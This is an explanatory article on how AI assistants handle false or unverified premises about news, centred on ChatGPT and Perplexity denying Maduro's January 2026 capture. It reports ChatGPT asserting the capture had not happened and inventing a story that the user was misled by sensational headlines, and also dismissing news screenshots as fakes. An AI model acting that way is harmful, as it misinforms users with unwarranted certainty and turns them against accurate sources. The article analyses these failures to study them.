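# How AI Assistants Handle False or Unverified Premises About Current Events

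## Premises in questions and the limits of what a model knows

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built around large language models, which learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Many of the questions people ask them about the news assume that some event took place. For example, "Why did the United States capture Nicolás Maduro?" assumes that US forces seized Maduro, then president of Venezuela, which they did on 3 January 2026. The assistant may have no record of the event because its model learned from older text, and it may then tell the user that a true report is false. With a different question, it may treat a false report as true.

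### What a question takes for granted

A premise is something a person takes for granted when asking a question. Linguists call it a presupposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as information that speakers mark as given, as opposed to their main content. Speakers can mark it with many ordinary words, such as "stopped". Anyone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals assumes that China used to stockpile them. The linguist Karttunen, in *Presuppositions*, includes questions among the constructions that work this way. Someone who asks "Where did John sleep?" assumes that John slept somewhere.

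The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see which assumptions remain. If one person says "It was because of oil that the United States captured Maduro" and another replies "It was not because of oil that the United States captured Maduro," they disagree about the motive, but both assume the capture happened. That assumption also remains when the sentence becomes a question, "Was it because of oil that the United States captured Maduro?", or follows an "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying several of these forms, because negation alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

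A direct answer to a "why" question completes the sentence "The United States captured Maduro because ...", and every completion implies that the capture happened. Even ruling out a motive, as in "not because of oil", implies it. Rumfitt's encyclopedia entry *Presupposition* (1998) gives a parallel case in which anyone who accepts or denies that Fred knows that the earth moves thereby accepts that the earth moves. Someone who doubts the premise of a question therefore has to address the premise instead of answering directly. They can deny it outright, as in the encyclopedia's example "Certainly not: there is no knave here." They can also question the premise without calling it false, as in a test by the linguist Kai von Fintel, presented in teaching notes from the EGG School (2016). On hearing that John stopped smoking, a listener can object, "Hey, wait a minute. I didn't know that John used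 to smoke."

Philosophers have long disagreed about what goes wrong when a premise is false. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it contains the false claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson answered in 1950 that such a sentence can lack a truth value, which makes "no" as poor a reply as "yes" when someone asks whether the king is bald. In the 1970s, Robert Stalnaker moved the discussion from sentences to speakers, treating a premise as something the speaker expects to be common ground already. When it isn't, listeners often add it to what they take to be shared, which linguists call accommodation. Accommodation keeps conversation moving, but it can also lead a cooperative listener to accept a false premise.

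A premise is false if what it assumes did not happen or is not so. It is unverified if the assistant can neither confirm nor refute it with the information available to it, whether or not it is true. The same premise can therefore be unverifiable for an assistant that works from training alone and easy to confirm for one that has just read the news, but whether it is false does not depend on the assistant. A question can also contain several premises. For example, "Why did soldiers in fatigues escort Maduro after his capture?" combines the true premise that Maduro was captured with the false premise that soldiers in fatigues escorted him. In *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, the fact-checker Tuquero (2026) traced a picture of US soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro to an X user who said he had made it with AI. In authentic pictures, the escorts wore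 no fatigues.

### Training data, the cutoff and what lies beyond it

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in its training data and adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, as a mix of publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model's memory is what it can state from this training without search or documents.

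A model's "knowledge cutoff" can mean either the date its training data end or the date after which the data are too sparse to rely on. These dates can be months apart, and Anthropic has published both. The late-2025 edition of its *Models overview* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive. The distinction is easy to miss when a source gives only one date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the overview lists a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only July 2025, the end of the training data.

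Tests also show that models know less about the months before their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about dated news events from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates when the average score dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Its refusal rate rose at the same points, from 29 to 47 to 95 percent, so part of each drop may come from training to decline questions rather than from missing text. An earlier study, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), suggests a cause in the training data. It measured how well models predicted successive monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they predicted the 2019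 versions best. Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls contain a good deal of old text, and that the usual removal of duplicates misses many near-copies. The models they tested are now old, but this mechanism is not specific to them.

A model reaches the public some time after its cutoff because developers have to filter the data and complete a long training run. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) puts the gap at seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap was about four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and thirteen for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, based on dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected. It can be shorter. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, evidently the cutoff, for Claude Fable 5.1, whose release TechSpot reported at the start of September. The gap between the cutoff and the present keeps growing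 for as long as people use the model. Asking the model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, although its declared cutoff was July 2024 and the measured drop was in September 2023.

Web search is the main remedy. When the user asks a question, the assistant fetches pages and gives their text to the model, which can then answer from them as well as from memory. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) explains that assistants do not search for every question because searching takes computing power and time. An automatic process determines whether to search, and companies do not disclose how it works.

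A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic uses one in its Claude apps to supply up-to-date information, such as the names of its current products, and to encourage certain behavior. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, but does not publish the versions used with search on.

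A developer can also put today's date in the system prompt, which gives the model a chance to notice that its knowledge is old, but this may have little effect. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) studied Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. With the current date in the system prompt and reasoning off (reasoning is a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps first), ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A model can therefore have learned about a change and still answer with outdated information, though these were single runs on 80 addresses, in an analysis that Phan and Nguyen had not planned in advance.

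### Four cases by time

How much an assistant could know about a premise depends on when the event happened relative to the model's training cutoff and to the question.

The first case is an event well before the cutoff. A user asks a model with a cutoff of June 2026 who shot Brian Thompson, the UnitedHealthcare chief executive who died outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The press had eighteen months to write about the killing before the cutoff, so the model very probably has a record of it and of much that followed. Its recall of details is less certain. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked five models about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before their cutoffs. It gave them nothing to read and told them to abstain if they did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 answered about 41 percent correctly and GPT-5.1 about 78 percent. These figures understate how often a model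 can assess a premise from this period, because a model that misses a detail may still have a record of the event.

Premises about the last months before a model's cutoff are harder to judge. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a provincial reform on 12 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. Both dates fall in the period that Anthropic's table lists as less reliable for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model whose data end in those weeks, as Phan and Nguyen put it, "may know the headline without the details". It could know that Vietnam was to have 34 provinces but not which new ward an old address belongs to. It might also know about a plan but not whether anyone carried it out.

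A model's memory holds almost nothing about events after its training cutoff, however large the event. On 3 January 2026, the day Maduro was captured, the magazine Wired tested a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of September 2024, and it answered that the capture had not happened. From memory alone, such an assistant could know only that it had no way to tell. With a search, it could know roughly what any newspaper reader knew. By 5 January, news organizations had covered the capture widely, and that day ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. In Lai and Huang's study, six models without a text to consult correctly answered between 1.3 and 10.0 percent of 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Some of those correct answers may have relied on older facts, since a question about a recent event can concern a fact that predates it.

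Finally, an event can be so recent that no reliable reports exist yet. beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* reproduces a passage from The Atlantic about the hours before President Trump announced the capture. Footage was already circulating on X, where people were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about it. A search at such a moment turns up clips and claims, some of which may be fabricated. An assistant could know at most that the claim is spreading and that no reliable source has confirmed it.

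An identically worded question about an event can fall under different cases, depending on when it is asked and which model answers it. The capture of Maduro was unconfirmed early on 3 January and public knowledge within hours, and it falls within the period covered by the training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff.

### Errors, correct outcomes and "I cannot tell"

An assistant is right when it accepts a true premise or rejects a false one, and wrong when it accepts a false premise or rejects a true one. It can also decline to take a position.

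| | Accepts the premise | Rejects the premise | Says that it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise is true | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection | No false claim, but the question stays open |
| Premise is false | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection | No false claim, but the mistake stays uncorrected |

An assistant makes a wrong rejection when it tells the user that a true premise is false. A flat denial is a rejection stated without any sign of doubt, such as "That didn't happen". An assistant makes a wrong acceptance when it answers as if a false premise were true, for instance by explaining why the soldiers wore fatigues. The table covers only how the assistant handles the premise. An assistant can correctly accept that the United States captured Maduro and still give the wrong reason for the capture.

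Whether "I cannot tell" is a good answer depends on what the assistant could have found out. Before reliable reports exist, it may be the only accurate reply. Two days later, if the assistant has a search tool, the same reply leaves the user without an answer that was easy to find. Researchers also differ in how they score it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge, with queries ranging from neutral enquiries to demands for an article supporting the claim. A language model labeled each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. A neutral answer counted as accurate only when the claim was of mixed truth, which is reasonable for claims that experts or reference works have already settled but would be a poor rule for breaking news.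 An overall score can also obscure poor results on one type of claim. With a low level of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B rose from 54 to 64 percent overall but fell from 26 to 7 percent on the mixed claims. Lai and Huang record abstentions and wrong answers under separate labels, which suits recent events better.

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about nine in ten of the days for which she announced a 90 percent chance of rain. An assistant's wording can be checked in the same way. If it answers "That didn't happen" a hundred times and the event did happen in thirty of those cases, its denials sound far too sure. If it answers "I can't confirm that" about a hundred events that its memory covers well, it doesn't sound sure enough. A single bad answer can't show whether an assistant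 is well calibrated, so an evaluator has to collect many answers, sort them by how certain they sound, and count how many in each group were right.

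## What four chatbots said about the capture of Nicolás Maduro

At about 2 a.m. local time on 3 January 2026, US helicopters flew over Caracas amid explosions. A few hours later, President Trump announced on Truth Social that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro and his wife and flown them out of the country. Attorney General Pam Bondi then posted that both faced charges in New York. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, nearly eight hours after the raid, Wired asked four AI assistants about it. Two confirmed the capture and explained it, while the other two said it had not happened.

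### The question and the answers

Wired asked four chatbots, "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader, Nicolás Maduro?" It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, which are the versions most people use, and the free version of Perplexity, an AI search service. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (2026) describes all four answers, and *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, reproduces the English wording of the two wrong ones.

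The question presupposes both an invasion and a capture, and the word "invade" was open to dispute. Some Slashdot readers argued that a raid without tanks on the ground is not an invasion. An assistant could reasonably have objected to the word and still confirmed the capture, but neither wrong answer made that distinction.

Gemini confirmed the attack. Its answer covered the US accusations of "narcoterrorism", the earlier build-up of US forces in the region, and the Venezuelan government's position that the operation was a pretext for gaining access to the country's oil and minerals. It cited 15 sources, including Wikipedia, The Guardian and the Council on Foreign Relations. Claude's answer was also up to date, which Rzeczpospolita attributes to Claude's web search tool. The newspaper does not quote the answer.

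ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." It then described recent tensions between the two countries and suggested how the user might have become confused. Perplexity, whose maker advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question", also rejected the premise and offered an explanation of where the user's idea came from.

### Which models gave them

Press accounts disagree about the ChatGPT model. Rzeczpospolita gives the cutoff of GPT-5.1 as 30 September 2024 and mentions GPT-5.2 as a more advanced model with a cutoff of 31 August 2025. Both dates match OpenAI's pages *GPT-5.1 Chat* and *GPT-5.2 Chat*. It is less clear which model a free user would have reached on 3 January. Gizmodo quotes an OpenAI note of 11 December 2025 telling free users that they would "now use GPT-5.2 Instant by default". A day later, Kanchwala (2025), in *ChatGPT 5.2 vs ChatGPT 5.1*, reported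 that paying subscribers would get the new model first and that there was no date for free users. If the rollout took several weeks, Wired may have tested either model.

Claude ran on Sonnet 4.5. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Flash Launched as Default Model in Gemini App* indicates that the free version of Gemini ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives that model's cutoff. Perplexity's free search sends questions to different models, and it is unknown which one handled Wired's question.

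| Assistant | Model | Knowledge cutoff | Answer on 3 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 Instant | 30 September 2024 or 31 August 2025 | Denied the capture |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (end of training data) | Confirmed it, using web search |
| Gemini | Gemini 3, probably Flash | January 2025 | Confirmed it, citing 15 sources |
| Perplexity | Unknown | Unknown | Denied the capture |

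It is unclear which of two models ChatGPT was running, but neither could have had a record of the capture, which came four months after the later model's training cutoff and fifteen months after the earlier one's. The models behind Claude and Gemini couldn't have had a record of it either, yet both products answered correctly. If ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, its training data were more recent than theirs, and it still gave the wrong answer. The cutoffs therefore don't explain why some answers were correct and others wrong. All four products could search the web, and why ChatGPT apparently did not is a question about search routing.

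### How the denials were built

ChatGPT relied on its training data and claimed much more than that data supported. It had grounds to say only that the data ended months before the question and contained no report of Maduro's capture.

ChatGPT first said, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." This denial covers the whole period up to the question, including months for which the model had no data. Under the words "Here's what actually has happened", ChatGPT then made a stronger claim, that "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela." If Maduro had died or resigned in December 2025 without being captured, the denial of his capture would have been true, but the claim that he was still in power would have been false. Supporting that claim required information about who governed Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and the model's training data contained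 none.

ChatGPT also tried to explain the user's supposed mistake. It suggested "a mix-up with real events", and said that confusion can come from "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" and "confusing sanctions, charges, or rhetoric with actual military action". This explanation could be right only if the capture had not happened and the user had also seen something misleading or misread something accurate. Wired's question mentioned no headline, post or website, so ChatGPT had no evidence that the user had done either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the explanation "complete fabrication" in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

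Each addition also lowers the chance that the whole answer is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant had good grounds to be 90 percent sure that no capture had taken place, and that sensational headlines caused 60 percent of mistaken questions of this kind. The assistant should then be 54 percent confident (0.9 × 0.6) that there was no capture and that headlines misled the user. Whatever the figures, the combined claim can't be more probable than the denial alone.

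In the published passages, ChatGPT hedged only its explanation of the user's supposed mistake: "What's likely going on is a mix-up". It denied the capture itself without any hedge. A reader could easily take this for careful writing, since the answer admits some doubt about how the user went wrong.

Perplexity's answer contains the same elements in a different style. It opens by saying that the premise "is not supported by credible reporting or official records". Taken literally, this is a claim about evidence and is more cautious than "That didn't happen", but it was also false. The president and the attorney general had already announced the capture and, as Marcus points out, accurate reporting existed when Wired asked. The wording also implies that the reporting had been checked. Perplexity then claimed that the US "has not successfully invaded or apprehended Maduro" and that he "remains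 the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". It suggested that any sensational claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events".

The phrase "as of late 2025" is the most useful part of that answer, because an attentive reader can infer from it that the information is at least a few days old. Columbia Journalism Review calls the answer "technically accurate" because of this phrase. That seems too generous, since the date applies only to the claim that Maduro remains president. The statement that "there has been no invasion" that led to his capture has no date, so an ordinary reader would assume it was true on the day of the answer.

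Columbia Journalism Review is more persuasive when it warns that such answers may convince users that someone has manipulated them. A user told only "That didn't happen" can check a news site and quickly learn that the assistant is wrong, but if the assistant also blames sensational headlines, the user has a reason to distrust the news site.

There was misinformation about the capture, including the AI-made picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. PolitiFact also found clips of supposed celebrations in Venezuela in which objects vanish and the flags are wrong. An assistant that had come across this material would have had reason to warn users about it. But the capture was real, and a fake picture of it is not evidence that it didn't happen.

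### Screenshots and a second test

*La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the regional Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that people on several AI forums said ChatGPT dismissed the news stories in circulation, and even the screenshots they offered as proof, as fakes or as rumors based on sensational headlines. Screenshots are easy to forge, so an assistant has good reason not to accept one as proof, but it needs evidence to call one fake. ChatGPT's explanation to Wired shows how a conversation can get stuck this way. If the assistant has already blamed misleading headlines for the user's belief, a screenshot of a headline looks like another misleading headline.

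The article is weaker evidence than Wired's test. It relies on forum users' accounts, includes no full conversations and doesn't say how many people had the experience. It also lists GPT-5.2's cutoff as June 2024, fourteen months earlier than the date on OpenAI's page.

It is unclear how long the denials lasted. Levante-EMV reports that they continued for most of the day and had stopped about 24 hours later. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Wired and concluded that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. A commenter on Slashdot wrote that the same question got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. These accounts are compatible if ChatGPT answered some users correctly while still denying the capture to others, in which case a correct answer that afternoon would be poor evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

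A test by the Indian news site Republic World supports this reading. On 5 January, the same day ChatGPT answered Columbia Journalism Review's researchers correctly, the site published a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. Its reporter first asked, "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026) reports that Gemini, Perplexity and Grok confirmed the capture and cited several sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about it but presented the reports as speculative.

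Unlike in the failure on 3 January, ChatGPT evidently had recent reports to work from this time and still did not accept what they said, so a search alone would not have fully fixed the problem. Wired's "why" question also assumed the capture had happened, whereas this one asked whether it had, so ChatGPT had no premise to reject and could simply have answered "yes".

ChatGPT, which had earlier treated Maduro's capture as doubtful, contradicted itself on later questions. The reporter asked whether the capture was the beginning of a US takeover, which assumes that the capture happened. ChatGPT accepted that premise, replying "Not yet in the strict sense" and pointing out that Venezuela still had working governing bodies. All four chatbots then answered yes when asked whether the US wanted Venezuela's oil. But when the reporter asked whether Trump's action was legal under international law,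 ChatGPT called the event fictitious and added that "Donald Trump is not the sitting US president." According to Republic World, it admitted the mistake only after a correction.

The mistake about Trump fits GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5.2, the model that Republic World assumes was running. Trump took office in January 2025, almost four months after GPT-5.1's cutoff but seven months before GPT-5.2's. The mistake doesn't settle which model it was, since models can give outdated answers about changes that their training data cover, as Phan and Nguyen found with Vietnam's provinces.

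Perplexity denied the capture when Wired asked about it, but confirmed it later in the Indian test. Its maker told Wired that the original question had been flagged as "likely fraud", an explanation about how the service routes questions.

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a later account published in April on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a long argument in which ChatGPT still denied that Maduro had been captured. By then the news was three months old and easy to look up, so the speed of events can't explain the answer. One user's conversation can show that the error still occurred in the spring, but not how often.

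### What the tests can support

Wired published one answer from each assistant. An assistant that denied the capture in one of every twenty attempts could have done so in that answer, and one that denied it half the time could have answered correctly. The results show that ChatGPT and Perplexity could make this error in January 2026, but not how often they made it or whether Claude and Gemini were generally more reliable.

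These errors also look more common than they are, because journalists and forum users have more reason to write about a chatbot that denies the day's biggest story than about one that answers correctly. Few people would have predicted that US forces would seize a sitting president in his own capital, and an assistant that denies it might still handle a more ordinary report correctly, such as a minister's resignation.

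Paying users may have had better answers. After the December change that Gizmodo reported, free users' harder questions were also no longer sent automatically to a reasoning model, although those users could still select that model themselves. Wired tested the free versions, which was a sensible way to find out what most people would see, but the test doesn't show how the same companies' stronger models would have answered.

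The models have since changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give 8 October 2026 as the start of GPT-6 Luna's rollout to free users, and Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 could answer Wired's original question from its training data, so the question would no longer test whether the model detects that it is being asked about something after its cutoff. A fair repetition needs an event that is newer than the model's training data but already covered by reliable news organizations, and several wordings of the question, each asked many times.

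Wired's question had a true premise, so an assistant that believed everything it read would have passed. Gemini's 15 sources are some evidence that it did more than go along with the question. A test of whether assistants check premises would have to mix true reports with invented ones of similar plausibility, then count both the true reports they reject and the invented ones they accept.

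## What a missing record shows, and how models misread it

ChatGPT's model had no report of Maduro's capture in its training data, and it answered Wired as if that gap proved he was still in power. The same kind of inference is often sound. If an airline's current timetable lists no direct flight between two cities, you can conclude that the airline doesn't fly the route. How strongly a missing record suggests that an event didn't happen depends on how likely the event was to leave one, and language models often misjudge this.

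### Databases and the closed-world assumption

False premises were a problem for programs that answered questions from a database, decades before chatbots. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, studied how such programs should respond. Suppose a travel agent asks one which passengers on Monday's flight from Vancouver to Toulouse ordered a vegetarian meal. If there is no such flight, "None" is true but leaves the agent believing that the flight exists. An indirect response corrects the premise instead, for example "There is no Monday flight from Vancouver to Toulouse."

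To make that correction, the program has to establish that the flight doesn't exist, but an airline's database lists only the flights that do. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the rule that allows this step and calls it the closed-world assumption. Under this rule, a program treats a simple statement of fact as false if it cannot prove it from the database. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so he concludes that it does not.

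Without this rule, a program can conclude little. Reiter describes a small database of four teachers and three students that records who teaches whom. Teachers a and b both teach student B, and no entry links teachers c or d to that student. Most people would say that c and d don't teach B. Strict logic doesn't support that conclusion, because the database never states that they don't. This stricter reading is called the open-world assumption, and under it anything the records neither state nor imply remains unknown. To get the expected answer, someone would have to record the four teacher-student pairs that exist and also state that the other eight don't. In most databases, such negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

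The closed-world assumption is only safe if the records are complete. Reiter writes that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether teacher a teaches student C, the missing entry could not count as a "no". *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, names the rule after this condition.

Reiter thought that most database applications met the condition. That is plausible for an airline, which can record each flight when it schedules it. But news events happen whether or not anyone adds them to a model's training data. A model's memory is more like a timetable printed in October, which gives good evidence about October's flights but none about a route that opens in December.

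Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can contradict the database. Suppose a model's training data end between the first round of a presidential election and the runoff. The data give good reason to believe that one of the two remaining candidates became president, but contain no record that either did. If the model treats each unrecorded victory as false, it concludes that neither candidate won, although one of them must have. Reiter proved that a consistent database avoids this contradiction if none of its statements presents positive facts as alternatives, as "the first candidate or the second won" does.

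The term "closed-world assumption" describes the inference in an answer like ChatGPT's. Developers do not program this assumption into language models, and the process that produced the answer may have been quite different.

### How much a missing record should count

A rule that requires complete records is too coarse for a model whose memory covers some periods well, some thinly and some not at all. Probability can deal with the cases in between:

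**Odds that the event happened = prior odds × (chance of this question if it happened ÷ chance of this question if it did not) × (1 − chance that the model would have a record if it happened)**

Odds are the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't, so a probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds describe how likely the event was before anyone asked about it. The middle ratio accounts for the evidence that the question itself provides. People seldom ask why a minister resigned unless they have heard that she did, so the question is more common when she really has. The last term is the chance that the model would have no record of a real event.

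As an invented example, suppose a minister had a 1 percent chance of resigning, and people are 100 times more likely to ask why she resigned if she did. Suppose also that the model would have a record of a real resignation 99 percent of the time. If the model is asked the question and has no record, the odds that she resigned are 1/99 × 100 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The probability is therefore about 1 percent, because the missing record cancels out the evidence from the question. If any resignation would have come after the cutoff, the model could not have a record of it, so the odds are 1/99 × 100 × 1, or about 1, which is a probability of about 50 percent.

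The two calculations differ only in the chance that a resignation would appear in the model's records. If a model treats its records as nearly complete when they contain nothing from the relevant period, it will estimate that the minister almost certainly didn't resign, when the chances are about even.

The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with two simplifications. It assumes that events that didn't happen leave no record, which ignores hoaxes and mistaken reports in the training data. It also assumes that people are equally likely to ask about a real event whether or not the model has a record of it. That is doubtful, since people tend to ask about recent news, which a model is least likely to have a record of. The formula should therefore use the chance of a record for the kind of event people are asking about now.

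This matters because a question often gives no date. If a real resignation has an 80 percent chance of coming after the cutoff, and a 99 percent chance of being recorded if it came before, the overall chance of a record is only about 20 percent (0.2 × 0.99). Without a record, the probability that the minister resigned is then about 45 percent. It gets close to 1 percent only if the model has good reason to believe that the question concerns a period its memory covers.

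### Varying the numbers

Other invented inputs show how much each one matters.

| Prior probability | How many times likelier the question is if the event is real | Chance of a record if the event is real | Probability that the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0% | 9% |
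| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 0% | 9% |
| 1% | 1 | 0% | 1% |

A small loss of coverage makes a missing record much weaker evidence that an event didn't happen. When the chance of a record falls from 99 to 90 percent, the probability that an event with no record happened rises from 1 to 9 percent. Coverage is probably in this range or lower for the last months before a model's cutoff, because its training data include little about them.

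The prior also rises with the time since the model's cutoff. If the minister has a 1 percent chance of resigning each month, the chance that she has resigned within twelve months of the cutoff is about 11 percent. If a user then asks the same question, and the model could not have a record of the resignation, the probability that she has resigned is about 93 percent. An assistant should therefore be less willing to deny such events a year after its cutoff than a month after it.

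Surprise is a poor reason to rule out a political event, because a sensational event makes far more people ask about it. Take an event with a prior probability of 0.1 percent. If users are 100 times more likely to ask about it when it has happened than when it hasn't, a question about it raises the probability to only 9 percent. If they are 1,000 times more likely to ask, the probability rises to 50 percent.

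An assistant can still firmly deny an absurd premise about events after its cutoff. For example, someone might ask why the Moon split in two last month. If the prior probability is one in a billion, then even if the question is 10,000 times likelier when the event is real, the formula gives a probability of only about one in 100,000. The assistant can reject the premise without any records from last month because its general knowledge about moons makes the event nearly impossible.

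When some users invent events to test an assistant, a question about an event becomes weaker evidence that it happened. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a typical resignation that happened, and ten ask about a comparable one that didn't, because they misread a headline or believed a rumor. The question is then 100 times more likely if the resignation is real, which raises the probability that it is real from a prior of 1 percent to 50 percent. If another 90 people invent the resignation to test the assistant, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability to 9 percent. If 990 people do so, the question is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1 percent.

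Suspicion of a trick question can therefore lead a model to reject a true premise even if it accounts for the fact that its records don't cover the period in question. Whether the suspicion is justified depends on how many real users ask trick questions, and an assistant tested mostly on such questions could easily overestimate that number. How improbable a premise must be before an assistant should deny it outright is a separate question.

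### What models can report about their own knowledge

To judge how likely it is to have a record of an event, a model needs a rough estimate of where its memory ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. They wanted to make financial backtests more reliable. In a backtest, a model "predicts" past prices, and the results mean little if the model has already memorized them.

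In one question, the model first had to pick the US inflation rate for June 2023 from 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 percent. In a separate prompt, each value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew the answer and once with an admission that it was guessing. The researchers could then compare the model's accuracy with its claims of knowledge. To score knowledge, they dropped figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally. Guessing would score about 27 percent on the remaining 1,340 facts.

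| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know far fewer facts than they got right, while the two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 percent of the facts and scored only a little above chance. These claims were still somewhat informative. GPT-5 was right 95 percent of the time when it claimed to know a fact and 61 percent of the time when it claimed not to.

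The gap for GPT-5 is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the 76 percent covers only the 1,340 scored facts, while the 38 percent covers all 2,226. The study's breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 percent of the scored facts. Picking a value from four is also easier than recalling it. Someone who honestly says they don't know Intel's closing price for January 2021 might still recognize it in a short list. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5 percent of the share prices but picked 59 percent correctly. The gaps were much smaller for the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are closer to news events than share prices are.

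The more useful result for an assistant interpreting a missing record is where each model's knowledge and claims stopped. Qian and colleagues estimated where knowledge stopped by finding the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above a threshold based on the model's results for 2015 to 2020, and they did the same for claims using the rate of claims. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. GPT-5 said it didn't know the answer for nearly all of the 231 scored facts after that point.

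That result makes it less likely that ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture simply because its model had no information about its own cutoff. The comparison is loose, since ChatGPT was running a later model than GPT-5 and Wired's question did not offer "I do not know this" as an answer. But a model may be able to report where its knowledge ends when a test includes that option, and still fail to use that information when a user assumes an event happened.

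Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, did worse. Its accuracy fell to chance on events after the second quarter of 2021, but its answers still indicated knowledge of events until the first quarter of 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. The exact boundaries depend on the threshold. A lower threshold lengthened the period in which answers indicated knowledge the model lacked from one quarter to six for GPT-4o, but left it at six or seven for Llama.

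A stated cutoff that is too late does little harm in a backtest, where the researcher only loses some usable months, but it is harmful for an assistant. If an assistant treats its memory as good until December 2023 when it holds almost nothing on a subject after mid-2021, it will take missing records from that gap as evidence that nothing happened. In the example of the minister, it would arrive at 1 percent instead of about 50. The size of this problem for news events is unknown. A model that can't identify the inflation rate for March 2022 may have been trained on a great deal of text about the war in Ukraine, and Qian and colleagues caution that the boundaries may differ for events described in text.

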